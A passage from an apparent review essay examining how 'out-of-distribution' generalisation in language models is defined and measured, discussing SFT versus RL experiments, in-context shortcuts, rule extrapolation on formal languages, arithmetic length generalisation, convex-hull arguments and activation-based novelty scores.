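Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, because the base model's answers were too rambling to earn any reward in RL. They then continued training from that same starting point with either SFT or RL, using equal computation. The table gives the percentage of card hands solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rule.

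| Task under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered them all. The same happened with changes in appearance. When the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, RL raised the score from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent and SFT lowered it to 13.7 per cent.

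The meaning of these numbers depends heavily on the choice of reference data. The changed rules were new to post-training but almost certainly not to pretraining. Many card games count a jack as 11, and people give directions with "left" and "right" far more often than with "north-east". At the starting point, the model already chose 80.8 per cent of the text navigation steps correctly under the supposedly unseen rule. The fall to 1.3 per cent is therefore the loss of an ability the model had, and the rise to 91.8 is an improvement in it. This is an important finding about fine-tuning, but it does not show that the model learned a rule that no stage of training had covered.

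"Memorizes" is also a strong word for what SFT did. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model that still counts jacks as 10 in new hands is applying a rule, though the wrong one. The title's claim about RL needs qualifying too. In the text version of the card game, RL gained 5.99 percentage points when a checking program could respond to ten attempts, but only 0.48 points with a single check. RL also could not restore performance under the changed rule when it started from a model that had already had too much SFT.

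*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a later paper on models that handle images and text, accepts that RL generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. It also cites work in which small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after RL. If better data can narrow or reverse the gap, the gap is partly due to the examples used for SFT rather than the method itself.

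### Examples in the prompt as reference data

Through in-context learning, a model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares such a prompt to a tiny dataset from the target task. A few examples can convey a labelling convention or a local rule, but if they are ambiguous, the model may infer a shortcut.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested this with English grammar. They gave models up to eight examples of a statement and the matching question, such as "The dogs near the gate have barked" and "Have the dogs near the gate barked?" (my own example, with the same structure as theirs). The examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

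The grammatical rule turns "The dogs that have eaten haven't barked" into the correct question, "Haven't the dogs that have eaten barked?", while the shortcut produces "Have the dogs that eaten haven't barked?". Write s(x) = 1 if the grammatical rule gives the right answer for sentence x, and p(x) = 1 if the shortcut does. The prompt examples and the in-distribution test have s = 1 and p = 1, and the OOD test has s = 1 and p = 0. A model that relies only on the shortcut will score 100 per cent on the in-distribution test and 0 on the OOD test.

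Most of the models did well in-distribution, but their OOD scores varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, clearly beat Llama 2 at forming questions despite having half as many parameters. So what a model learned from the prompt seemed to depend on earlier stages of its training.

Mueller and colleagues found a similar weakness with HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer near the judge slept" does not imply "The judge slept", even though it contains those words in that order. GPT-4 was right on 97 per cent of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first and 64 per cent of those where it didn't. Asking models to write out their reasoning often made them rely more on the shortcut of matching words. When asked to do this, one version of GPT-3.5 fell from 91 to 57 per cent on the pairs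 where the second sentence didn't follow and rose from 72 to 97 per cent on the others. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the test's design is still a good way to tell whether a model is using a rule or a shortcut.

One result seems to conflict with that of Chu and colleagues. The only GPT-3.5 model known to have had RL from human feedback generalised worse than similar models without it. Mueller and colleagues rightly call this preliminary, since OpenAI had not published enough to isolate the cause. That model was also rewarded for answers that people liked, whereas Chu and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could verify. Still, neither experiment supports a conclusion as broad as "RL generalises".

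The questions in the OOD test use ordinary English grammar, which pretraining must have covered extensively, so they are OOD only with respect to the prompt. The taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues classifies a prompted model without further training as pretrain–test, so its locus axis has no category for the shift between prompt and test that Mueller and colleagues created. To include that shift, the axis would have to count the prompt as an additional source of training data.

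### Choosing a flattering stage

One objection to a stage-relative definition is that it makes OOD generalisation too easy to claim. Researchers can pick the narrowest dataset the model was trained on, find a test that differs from it, and report success. For example, the results of Chu and colleagues are consistent with the claim that RL generalises to unseen rules, but also with the much less impressive-sounding claim that RL preserves and sharpens what the model learned in pretraining while SFT damages it.

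Researchers choose a stage of training to compare a test with even when they don't name it, and naming it lets readers see the choice. Readers may not think to ask about pretraining if a paper calls a card rule just "OOD" rather than "OOD with respect to post-training". Hupkes and colleagues propose an evaluation card on which researchers mark the locus of each experiment, and Wang, Liu and colleagues want every test input labelled with the stage whose distribution it departs from.

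I find the reply persuasive only if authors report every stage, including those for which the test is familiar.

Researchers who report only one stage of training can choose the one that suits their claim. Outsiders can check the report for an open model such as Olmo 3, but for most commercial models the entry for pretraining should be "unknown". Mueller and colleagues, for example, could not rule out that their test sentences were in the pretraining data. They asked the GPT models whether they had been trained on the dataset. The answers did not indicate that they had, but this is weak evidence because a language model has no reliable record of its training data.

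## Out-of-distribution as new combinations, greater length or broken rules

The statistical definition does not distinguish a typo from an extra step of reasoning, even when the stage of training is specified. Some researchers therefore define OOD by structure and treat the probability of the input as secondary. They count a test input as OOD if a correct answer requires using the rule behind the training data in a way that no training example did.

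This definition sorts the items in the invented example more usefully. Item D, the question with typos, is not OOD, because the model trained on the same question in ordinary spelling. Item B is OOD, at least as Wang, Yue and colleagues apply the definition to two-hop questions, because no training question chained another fact to Finn's birth year. Item E is also OOD, because it takes three steps and the training questions took at most two.

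### Combinations, lengths and broken rules

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. In one version of SCAN, the command test that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, but it also contains commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The test includes "jump twice", for which the right output is two jumps. COGS does the same with grammatical positions, as in the "hedgehog" example. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that research on both tests found large drops in performance on the OOD inputs.

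In length generalisation, the test inputs are longer than any in training. A model might train on sums of three-digit numbers, such as 349 + 705, and then be tested on 1,349 + 2,705. The rule is still to add column by column and carry, but there are more columns.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer idea, rule extrapolation. The paper uses formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow stated rules. The language aⁿbⁿ contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Its strings follow a count rule (equal numbers of a's and b's) and an order rule (every a comes before every b). The prompt bbaab breaks the order rule, and nothing added at the end can repair that. Adding one more a would still make the numbers equal, and a model that completes the prompt this way has extrapolated the count rule.

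This reverses the usual test of composition. In SCAN, the model is trained on the parts separately and has to combine them. In the aⁿbⁿ training data, the two rules always hold together, and the test is whether the model can follow one when the other is broken.

### The aⁿbⁿ experiment

Mészáros and colleagues trained small models from scratch on all 128 strings of aⁿbⁿ up to 256 symbols long. They prompted the models with every eight-symbol string of a's and b's, 256 in all. Only five of these prompts can begin an aⁿbⁿ string, namely those that start with at least four a's and have only b's after them. The other 251 have zero probability under the training distribution.

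The model completes each prompt by repeatedly adding the token to which it assigns the highest probability, until it produces an end marker. The researchers check the count rule on the whole string but the order rule only on the completion, since the prompt has usually broken it already. For example, after the prompt abbb, the completion aa passes the order check and abaa fails it.

They repeated the procedure with five other languages and compared five architectures. The first was the Transformer, which most large language models use. The LSTM is an older network that reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of earlier tokens, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba also reads in sequence but has a different way of selecting what to keep, and the fifth architecture was a simple linear model. The table shows the percentage of OOD prompts for which the finished string followed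 the unbroken rule, averaged over five training runs. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks every token with equal probability.

| Language | Rule to keep | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 51.3 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
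| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 15.4 | 27.5 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 0 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Round and square brackets, nested | Square brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Round and square brackets, paired only | Square brackets paired | 12.7 | 0 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The Transformer did best on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and nested brackets, and worst on the two languages that require an even number of a's. Those two low scores are weak evidence about extrapolation, because the Transformer also did badly on in-distribution prompts in those languages. Transformers are known to have trouble telling odd from even counts.

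On aⁿbⁿ, every architecture except the linear model followed both rules perfectly in-distribution, so the OOD scores are easier to interpret. But chance is too low a baseline, because 69 of the 251 OOD prompts already have equal numbers of a's and b's. A model that stops immediately after every prompt, as the linear model did, therefore scores 27.5 per cent. Mamba's 29.6 per cent is thus little evidence of extrapolation. The Transformer's 65.7 per cent is much better evidence, although the standard deviation across its runs was 16 points.

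The ranking of the architectures is less certain than the existence of the effect. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest rule-following accuracy that each model reached, which overstates the performance of all of them. When they sampled each token in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one, the LSTM seemed to do best.

### Why low test loss does not settle what a model will do

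The Transformer extrapolated the count rule best even though it had a slightly higher test loss than the LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba. Test loss is the average of −log P over the test data, where P is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain why this is possible.

A language model assigns next-token probabilities after every possible preceding text, but the test loss depends only on those that follow text in the test data. If a prompt has zero probability under the data distribution, the model's probabilities after that prompt could be anything without changing the loss.

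Suppose that the data consist of just two strings, ab and aabb, which occur equally often. The best possible model gives each a probability of one half, for a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per string. Take two models that both do exactly this. Neither ever starts a string with b, but one can still give them b as a prompt:

- Model 1 adds an a with probability 0.9 and then stops. Otherwise it stops at once.
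- Model 2 adds an a with probability 0.1 and then stops. Otherwise it stops at once.

Model 1 obeys the count rule 90 per cent of the time and Model 2 only 10 per cent, yet both have the lowest possible loss. Even unlimited test data from the same distribution would not distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer on aⁿbⁿ, strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Over 20 runs, it kept the numbers of a's and b's equal after an average of 43.7 per cent of OOD prompts. They also trained one version with additional helpful examples and another with misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the OOD prompts differed widely.

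Hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero in web text, but two models can also behave differently on a very rare prompt while fitting the data almost equally well. Suppose that one string in a million begins with b, that nine in ten of those continue with an a and then stop, and that both models give b the correct one-in-a-million chance of coming first. Model 2 is then measurably worse than Model 1, but only by about 0.0000025 bits per string. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. Under certain assumptions about the training data, they start from a model that learns from the examples in its prompt and construct another that gives a different answer after long prompts, although the difference in overall fit can be made as small as one likes.

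The argument implies that something other than the loss, such as the architecture, the training procedure or the random starting values, must determine how models behave on such prompts. Researchers call the resulting tendencies inductive biases.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows these tendencies in an experiment that trained 270 small Transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every invalid string met neither condition. A model could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy in-distribution. The OOD test used strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

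The models fell into distinct groups. Some accepted these strings, as the counting rule implies, and others rejected them, as the nesting rule implies. A small group judged the strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. That shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, so these models can't have been relying on it in-distribution. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers followed either rule, depending on the random seed and on weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameters.

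### Addition with more digits than in training

A model that has learned a definite rule can also score zero on an OOD test. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small Transformers on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers. The models got almost 100 per cent of unseen three-digit sums right and 0 per cent of longer ones, and more training didn't help.

The wrong answers had a pattern. For 1,349 + 2,705 the model's answer was 1,054, which is the sum of 349 and 705. Xu and colleagues compared the outputs with the formula

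f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000),

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. The two agreed for every pair of numbers below 10,000. The models had learned to ignore the thousands digit. Models trained on multiplication did the same, so that 3,128 × 4,256 gave the product of 128 and 256.

The format of the data largely explains this. The researchers padded every number with zeros to a fixed width, so in training the thousands place always contained a zero and had no effect on the answer. When they trained a model on numbers whose tens digit was always zero, it ignored the tens digit in the test. In both cases the model had learned a rule that fitted all the training data but was not addition.

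Xu and colleagues suggest that the finding may apply to large language models because it held for three sizes of network, but all three were tiny, so this is weak evidence. A follow-up by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, attributes the error to how the model represents positions. With absolute positions, the model ties what it learns about the tens column to that place in the sequence. With relative positions, only the distances between digits matter, so a procedure learned on the tens column can also work on the thousands. According to their theory, which assumes unlimited training, addition should then extend to longer numbers except when a carry passes through a long run of columns. Multiplication should not, because it lacks this column-by-column regularity.

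The follow-up also discusses a case where a good score on longer inputs is misleading. Transformers trained to add numbers modulo 100 extend perfectly to longer numbers, whereas the same models trained on addition modulo 101 fail. The remainder after dividing by 100 depends only on the last two digits, so a model that ignores the thousands digit scores 100 per cent, though the same defect gives 0 per cent on ordinary addition. The model can therefore solve the longer inputs using only the part of the rule it needed for the shorter ones.

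These studies from 2023 and 2024 used small models, and later work has complicated their findings without overturning them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers from hundreds of random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, in a format designed to help, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, so a single run is poor evidence of what an architecture can do.

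In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models were trained on addition up to length 16 and on related tasks up to length 32. Their accuracy on additions of length 17 to 32 varied greatly with the models' starting values, and it stayed low beyond length 32. Whether length 20 counts as new therefore depends on whether the reference data includes the related tasks.

A model may fail on longer sums for reasons that have little to do with adding. In one experiment in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a Mamba model learned to pass five-digit sums to a calculator. It only had to write a command containing the two numbers, yet it generalised little or not at all to longer numbers. It may have had trouble copying them. The protocol in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests copying separately from binary addition, so researchers can check whether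 a model has this problem.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found the same problem in large commercial models. It tested several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Newer models may do better. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the sums in the training data were, so the paper tests long addition but not clearly length generalisation.

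A decline with length doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule. A model, like a person, can apply the right procedure and still make slips. If it gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get 82 per cent of 20-digit answers right and 37 per cent of 100-digit ones. A sudden collapse just past the training length would be stronger evidence, because nothing about the task changes there. Barman and colleagues report such a collapse in their addition experiments. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

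### The choice of rule

The structural definition depends on a rule "behind" the data, and the most serious objection to it is that the data do not determine that rule. Barman and colleagues make the point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums are consistent with addition, but also with an operation that Kripke calls "quus":

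- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Those past sums don't determine whether the person should answer 68 + 57 with 125 or 5. The models that ignored the thousands digit are a real example of this problem, because their rule matches addition on every sum in the training range but not beyond it.

Even in an invented language, which answers count as correct depends on how the experimenter describes the rules. The strings of aⁿbⁿ are also exactly the strings of even length whose first half is all a's and whose second half is all b's. Under this description, the prompt bbaab breaks the rule about the first half, but the model can still follow the rule about the second half by adding bbb. The result, bbaabbbb, has two a's and six b's, so it breaks the rule that their numbers must be equal. Adding a single a, as Mészáros and colleagues would want, gives bbaaba,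 which satisfies that rule but breaks the one about the second half. Changing the description therefore reverses which answer is correct, even though the training data and the prompt stay the same. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could be defined in other equivalent ways.

One reply is to prefer the simplest rule. Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the training data and gives each a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. If two explanations fit the data equally well, one whose shortest program is ten bits shorter gets 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much weight. They see signs of a similar preference in real training. Their Transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which they take to be the simpler rule, and later learned to produce equal numbers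 of each.

This does not help much in settling disputes. No algorithm can compute K in general, and its value depends on the programming language, so a rule that is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language could easily be longer in another. What counts as simple also varies between trained networks. In the bracket experiments of Li and colleagues, weight decay, which one might expect to favour simpler rules, pushed models with one or three layers towards counting and models with two layers towards nesting. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adds that more context can make the problem worse. When a model sees all the earlier working, and not just the current subproblem, a wrong rule may be easier to describe than the intended one.

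A better reply is that many rules do not depend on the experimenter. The sum of 1,349 and 2,705 is 4,054 whatever a model was trained on, because people use "+" for addition and correct anyone who uses it otherwise. Kripke gave a similar answer. Barman and colleagues respond that a model taking a test is scored against a fixed list of answers, not corrected by a community, and that no finite test can prove that a model has the general rule. That is true, but it is equally true of people. Testing sums of many lengths can still rule out particular wrong rules, such as ignoring the thousands digit, which is what one wants from a test in practice. The objection is therefore much stronger against aⁿbⁿ than against arithmetic.

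### Prompts with no correct continuation

Another difficulty with rule extrapolation is that a prompt such as bbaab may have no correct continuation. A model could make the numbers of a's and b's equal, follow the order rule in what it adds, or stop because the string already breaks a rule. The training data give no reason to prefer any of these. Mészáros and colleagues say that keeping the unbroken rule seems rational or at least desirable, but admit that they have no reason why it should count as rational. It is also unclear whether people agree with the scoring. In a pilot study, 14 participants saw three complete strings of aⁿbⁿ and then finished five OOD prompts. They did better at keeping their own additions in order than at making the numbers equal. The sample is far too small to establish much, but the results don't support the idea that the count rule is the obvious one to preserve.

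The defence is that the test checks whether the completion has a certain property, which many completions may have, so it does not need a unique right answer. A score of 65.7 per cent then describes what the model tends to do, and calling it a success requires a separate argument.

That argument is easier to make for chess, where the rules still apply to positions absent from training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the best move in a position. They removed some 2.5 million positions from a set of about 528 million because a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on positions of this kind. Any legal move counts as keeping the rules, and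 most positions allow several.

All of the model's moves were legal in-distribution. Its moves were legal 97.2 per cent of the time on boards with extra pieces, 97.6 per cent with two bishops on the same colour, and 90.2 per cent on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. In the OOD puzzles, its only illegal moves were of pinned pieces, which have to stay where they are to shield the king. It made such moves in 4 of the 342 cases in which a piece was pinned.

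The quality of the moves declined more. The model chose the same move as Stockfish, a leading chess program, in 56.3 per cent of ordinary test positions, 30.5 per cent of those with extra pieces and 2 per cent of those with many knights. Some of this drop may reflect positions with several good moves, where two strong players could easily choose differently. On the boards with many knights, though, the model still followed the rules for moving pieces, but its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8 per cent of the time.

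## Out-of-distribution as distance from what the model has seen

The chess model agreed with Stockfish less often as the positions became stranger. The label "OOD" covers both boards with a few extra pieces and boards crowded with knights, although the second kind is much further from ordinary chess. Some researchers therefore treat OOD as a distance, and ask how far a test input is from anything in the reference data and how quickly success falls as that distance grows.

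In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42, argues that debates about generalisation go in circles because people treat "out of distribution" as "a discrete, static concept" and then each draw the line in a different place. He proposes treating generalisation as a continuous spectrum, measured by how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen.

Let d(x, D) be the distance of a test input x from the reference data D. A model's OOD performance is then a curve s(r), the success rate on inputs at distance r, rather than a single score. Two models might both average 50 per cent, one by solving half the tasks at every distance and the other by solving nearly all the close ones and hardly any of the distant ones. Which model generalises better depends on which distances one cares about.

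### Is there a sharp boundary?

Some people who use language models heavily think there is a boundary beyond which the models become unreliable. In their experience, a model that has been writing excellent code can suddenly fail to grasp a project's most basic premise once the project becomes really new. They compare this to fitting a curve to points on a graph. The curve stays close to the truth among the points but may shoot off in any direction beyond them. On this account, the boundary is easy to overlook because the training data covers so much. For example, a model that writes a C compiler in Rust may only be combining the many compilers and many Rust programs in its training data.

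If combining familiar things counts as staying inside the distribution, it is hard to name a task that lies outside it. Concluding that a task was outside because a model failed at it explains nothing unless such failures can be predicted in advance. A model may instead fail on a new project because that is where users are most likely to leave out information it needs. Any program that isn't a lookup table also goes a little beyond what it was given, even if it only changes the tense of a memorised sentence.

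People who believe in a boundary can reply that a vague description may still identify a real weakness. A game that mixes chess and draughts is new, but its parts are familiar. *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, seems new in a deeper way. The example is not ideal, because players have discussed the game online since it came out in 2019, so it is close to text on the web even if it is far from most other games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model has beaten the game's first stages.

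The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a less familiar subject lowers a model's reliability from 99 to 90 per cent per step, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from about 61 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A gradual loss of reliability per step would then look sudden to the user, so reports of sudden failure are compatible with a graded view. To find out how reliability actually changes with distance, one would need to measure the distance.

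A reader commenting on Goel's essay suggests that the ordinary theory of generalisation may still hold for each token when a model writes out its reasoning, because each token is a separate prediction based on the question and everything written so far. A question could then be far from the training data even if every step towards its answer is close to it.

### Chollet's levels of generalisation

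*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) sets out the most developed graded scheme. Its lowest level, local generalisation, means handling new inputs from a known distribution for a task the developers had in mind, as when a spam filter correctly sorts new email. Broad generalisation means handling a wide range of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee, as when a household robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered.

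All five items in the invented example are at or near the local level on this scale, even the three-step question, because a developer could easily have listed them in advance. Most of the laboratory tests that researchers call OOD are probably also near the bottom.

Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. A chess program with hand-written rules can handle a position it has never encountered, but the programmer supplied the skill. Similarly, a language model developer who knows the format of a test can produce thousands of practice problems like it. Every question on the test is then new to the model, even though the developer prepared the model for it. shash42 thinks this is now routine, because developers need only a description of the distribution to train for it.

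To allow for this, Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account what it started with. For a single task, his formula is roughly

efficiency ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system from the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full definition averages this ratio over many tasks and possible courses of training, and gives more weight to more valuable skills. It divides by priors and experience because, with unlimited amounts of either, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has no ability to generalise.

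Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest good solution that one could not get from the shortest solution to the training examples. If a model trains on three-digit sums and is tested on ten-digit ones, and the shortest program that fits all the training sums is ordinary addition, the difficulty is zero, because that program already adds ten-digit numbers. Yet the small Transformers that learned to ignore the thousands digit got every longer sum wrong. Generalisation difficulty therefore describes how much the training data leave undetermined, not how hard a given model will find the test.

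The measure is also very hard to apply, because it requires finding the shortest program and knowing what a model learned from trillions of tokens. Chollet did not expect broad agreement and offered the definition as a practical basis for new tests. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt matters little for OOD generalisation, where the proposal is useful because it recognises that a score on new tasks means little unless we know how much preparation went into it.

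### The convex hull

None of this gives a distance between two pieces of text. A popular stand-in is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many researchers call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and expect models to do well at the first and badly at the second.

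Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this picture fails when each data point consists of many numbers. One of their examples uses the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and it also applies to text. Suppose we describe each text by its answers to 30 yes-or-no questions (Is it a question? Does it mention a person?), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An average of 0s and 1s is 1 only if they are all 1, and 0 only if they are all 0. A new text can therefore be a weighted average of training texts only if every text in the average matches it on all 30 answers. Even if the training data contained all of the other billion or so combinations, a text with the one missing combination would still be outside the hull.

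The paper also cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that is about 10¹³, roughly the number of tokens in a large pretraining corpus. Language models represent each token with thousands of numbers. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. They used a trained image classifier that represents each picture with 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With ten numbers, 90 per cent of ImageNet test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30.

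Image classifiers do well on test images outside the convex hull of their training data, so being outside the hull can't explain why a model fails. It also has little to do with a change of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which uses the same definition, notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test sets come from the same distribution.

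Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for the hull in the wrong space. If two training points lie on a circle at 0 and 90 degrees, a test point at 45 degrees is between them as an angle but outside their hull in the plane, because the straight line joining them cuts inside the circle. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that he could compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer to eight, or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull.

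This may be partly an effect of compression, since Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common methods for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions make some corners of a cube appear to lie between others. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the layer to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare those inside with those outside. Being inside made little reliable difference to whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor, and the network did worse on distant images even when they were inside the hull.

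That supports treating OOD as a matter of degree rather than a sharp boundary, at least for small image classifiers. It leaves open how to represent sentences as points. Most methods would place "In what year was Carla's friend born?" very close to "In what year was Eva's friend born?", because only a name differs. Under the structural definition, though, the first question is in-distribution and the second is OOD.

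### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, nevertheless make the convex hull part of a definition of what language models cannot do. They place a task beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, once one has converted everything to vectors.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training text do not encode.
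- It concerns information that first became available after the latest training document.

They predict that performance declines smoothly as a task approaches the horizon and collapses beyond it. They also think that neither larger models nor better prompts can move a model across it.

The first condition can't separate tasks inside the horizon from those beyond it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every new text is outside the hull, so a routine summary of a new article would be beyond the horizon. Yet Kimuya and colleagues list summarising literature among the tasks inside it. They require only "an appropriate vector space", which could be a compressed one like Bonnasse-Gahot's, but then the position of the horizon depends on the choice of compression.

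Their experiment doesn't solve the definition's problems. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write scripts that would generate measurements from a short circuit protected by diodes, and compared the results with real measurements. In the real data, voltage and current each had their own sensor noise, so the values departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. In one generated dataset, for which the model had received only the nominal voltages and currents, the values agreed with Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁶ ohms because the script calculated one quantity from the others. When the model also received the full procedure, including the diodes, the generated voltages all stayed in a range where the diodes have little effect.

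The second failure is more informative than the first because the model had the description it needed. But according to Kimuya and colleagues, the circuit meets all three conditions, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. Adding independent noise takes only a line or two of code, and leaving it out looks more like a poor simulation than a limit of the architecture. Unless someone specifies in advance where the horizon lies, the term only names failures after they happen.

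### Reading unfamiliarity from a model's activations

One can also use the vectors that the model itself computes, instead of choosing a vector space. Suresh and colleagues tried this with their small model, an eight-layer version of GPT-2 trained on simple stories without typos. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each internal vector x (512 numbers) as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. The autoencoder computes feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as Dz, where D is a learned matrix. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns short descriptions of the vectors that ordinary stories produce.

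An unfamiliar input should then need a longer description. As the researchers put typos into more of the words, the number of active features rose almost in a straight line, to nearly 30 per cent above normal when every word had one. They combined the two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. In the second, pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. The weight is zero for a feature that half of the examples activate and about 6.9 for one that one in a thousand activates. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the vector badly or uses rare features to do so.

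The score had some practical use. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on examples sorted by energy, and those above the 70th percentile reduced its error on text with typos by over 3 per cent more than those in the lowest tenth did.

The energy score is less convincing as a measure of distance from the training data, because it depends on what the autoencoder was trained on. The small model's autoencoder was trained on the same stories as the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used an existing autoencoder trained on a million chat conversations, so a high score may only mean that a prompt is unlike those chats. A text may also activate more features because it is more varied, even if it is familiar. Finally, the method needs access to the model's internals, so Suresh and colleagues could not calculate an energy score for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose accuracy on MMLU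 fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent when 5 per cent of the words had typos.

### Problems newer than the model

Researchers who write their own training data can define and measure a task's distance from it, as some have done in program synthesis. Outsiders studying a commercial model can't see its training corpus or activations, so they have to use indirect evidence to find tasks that are probably far from the training data.

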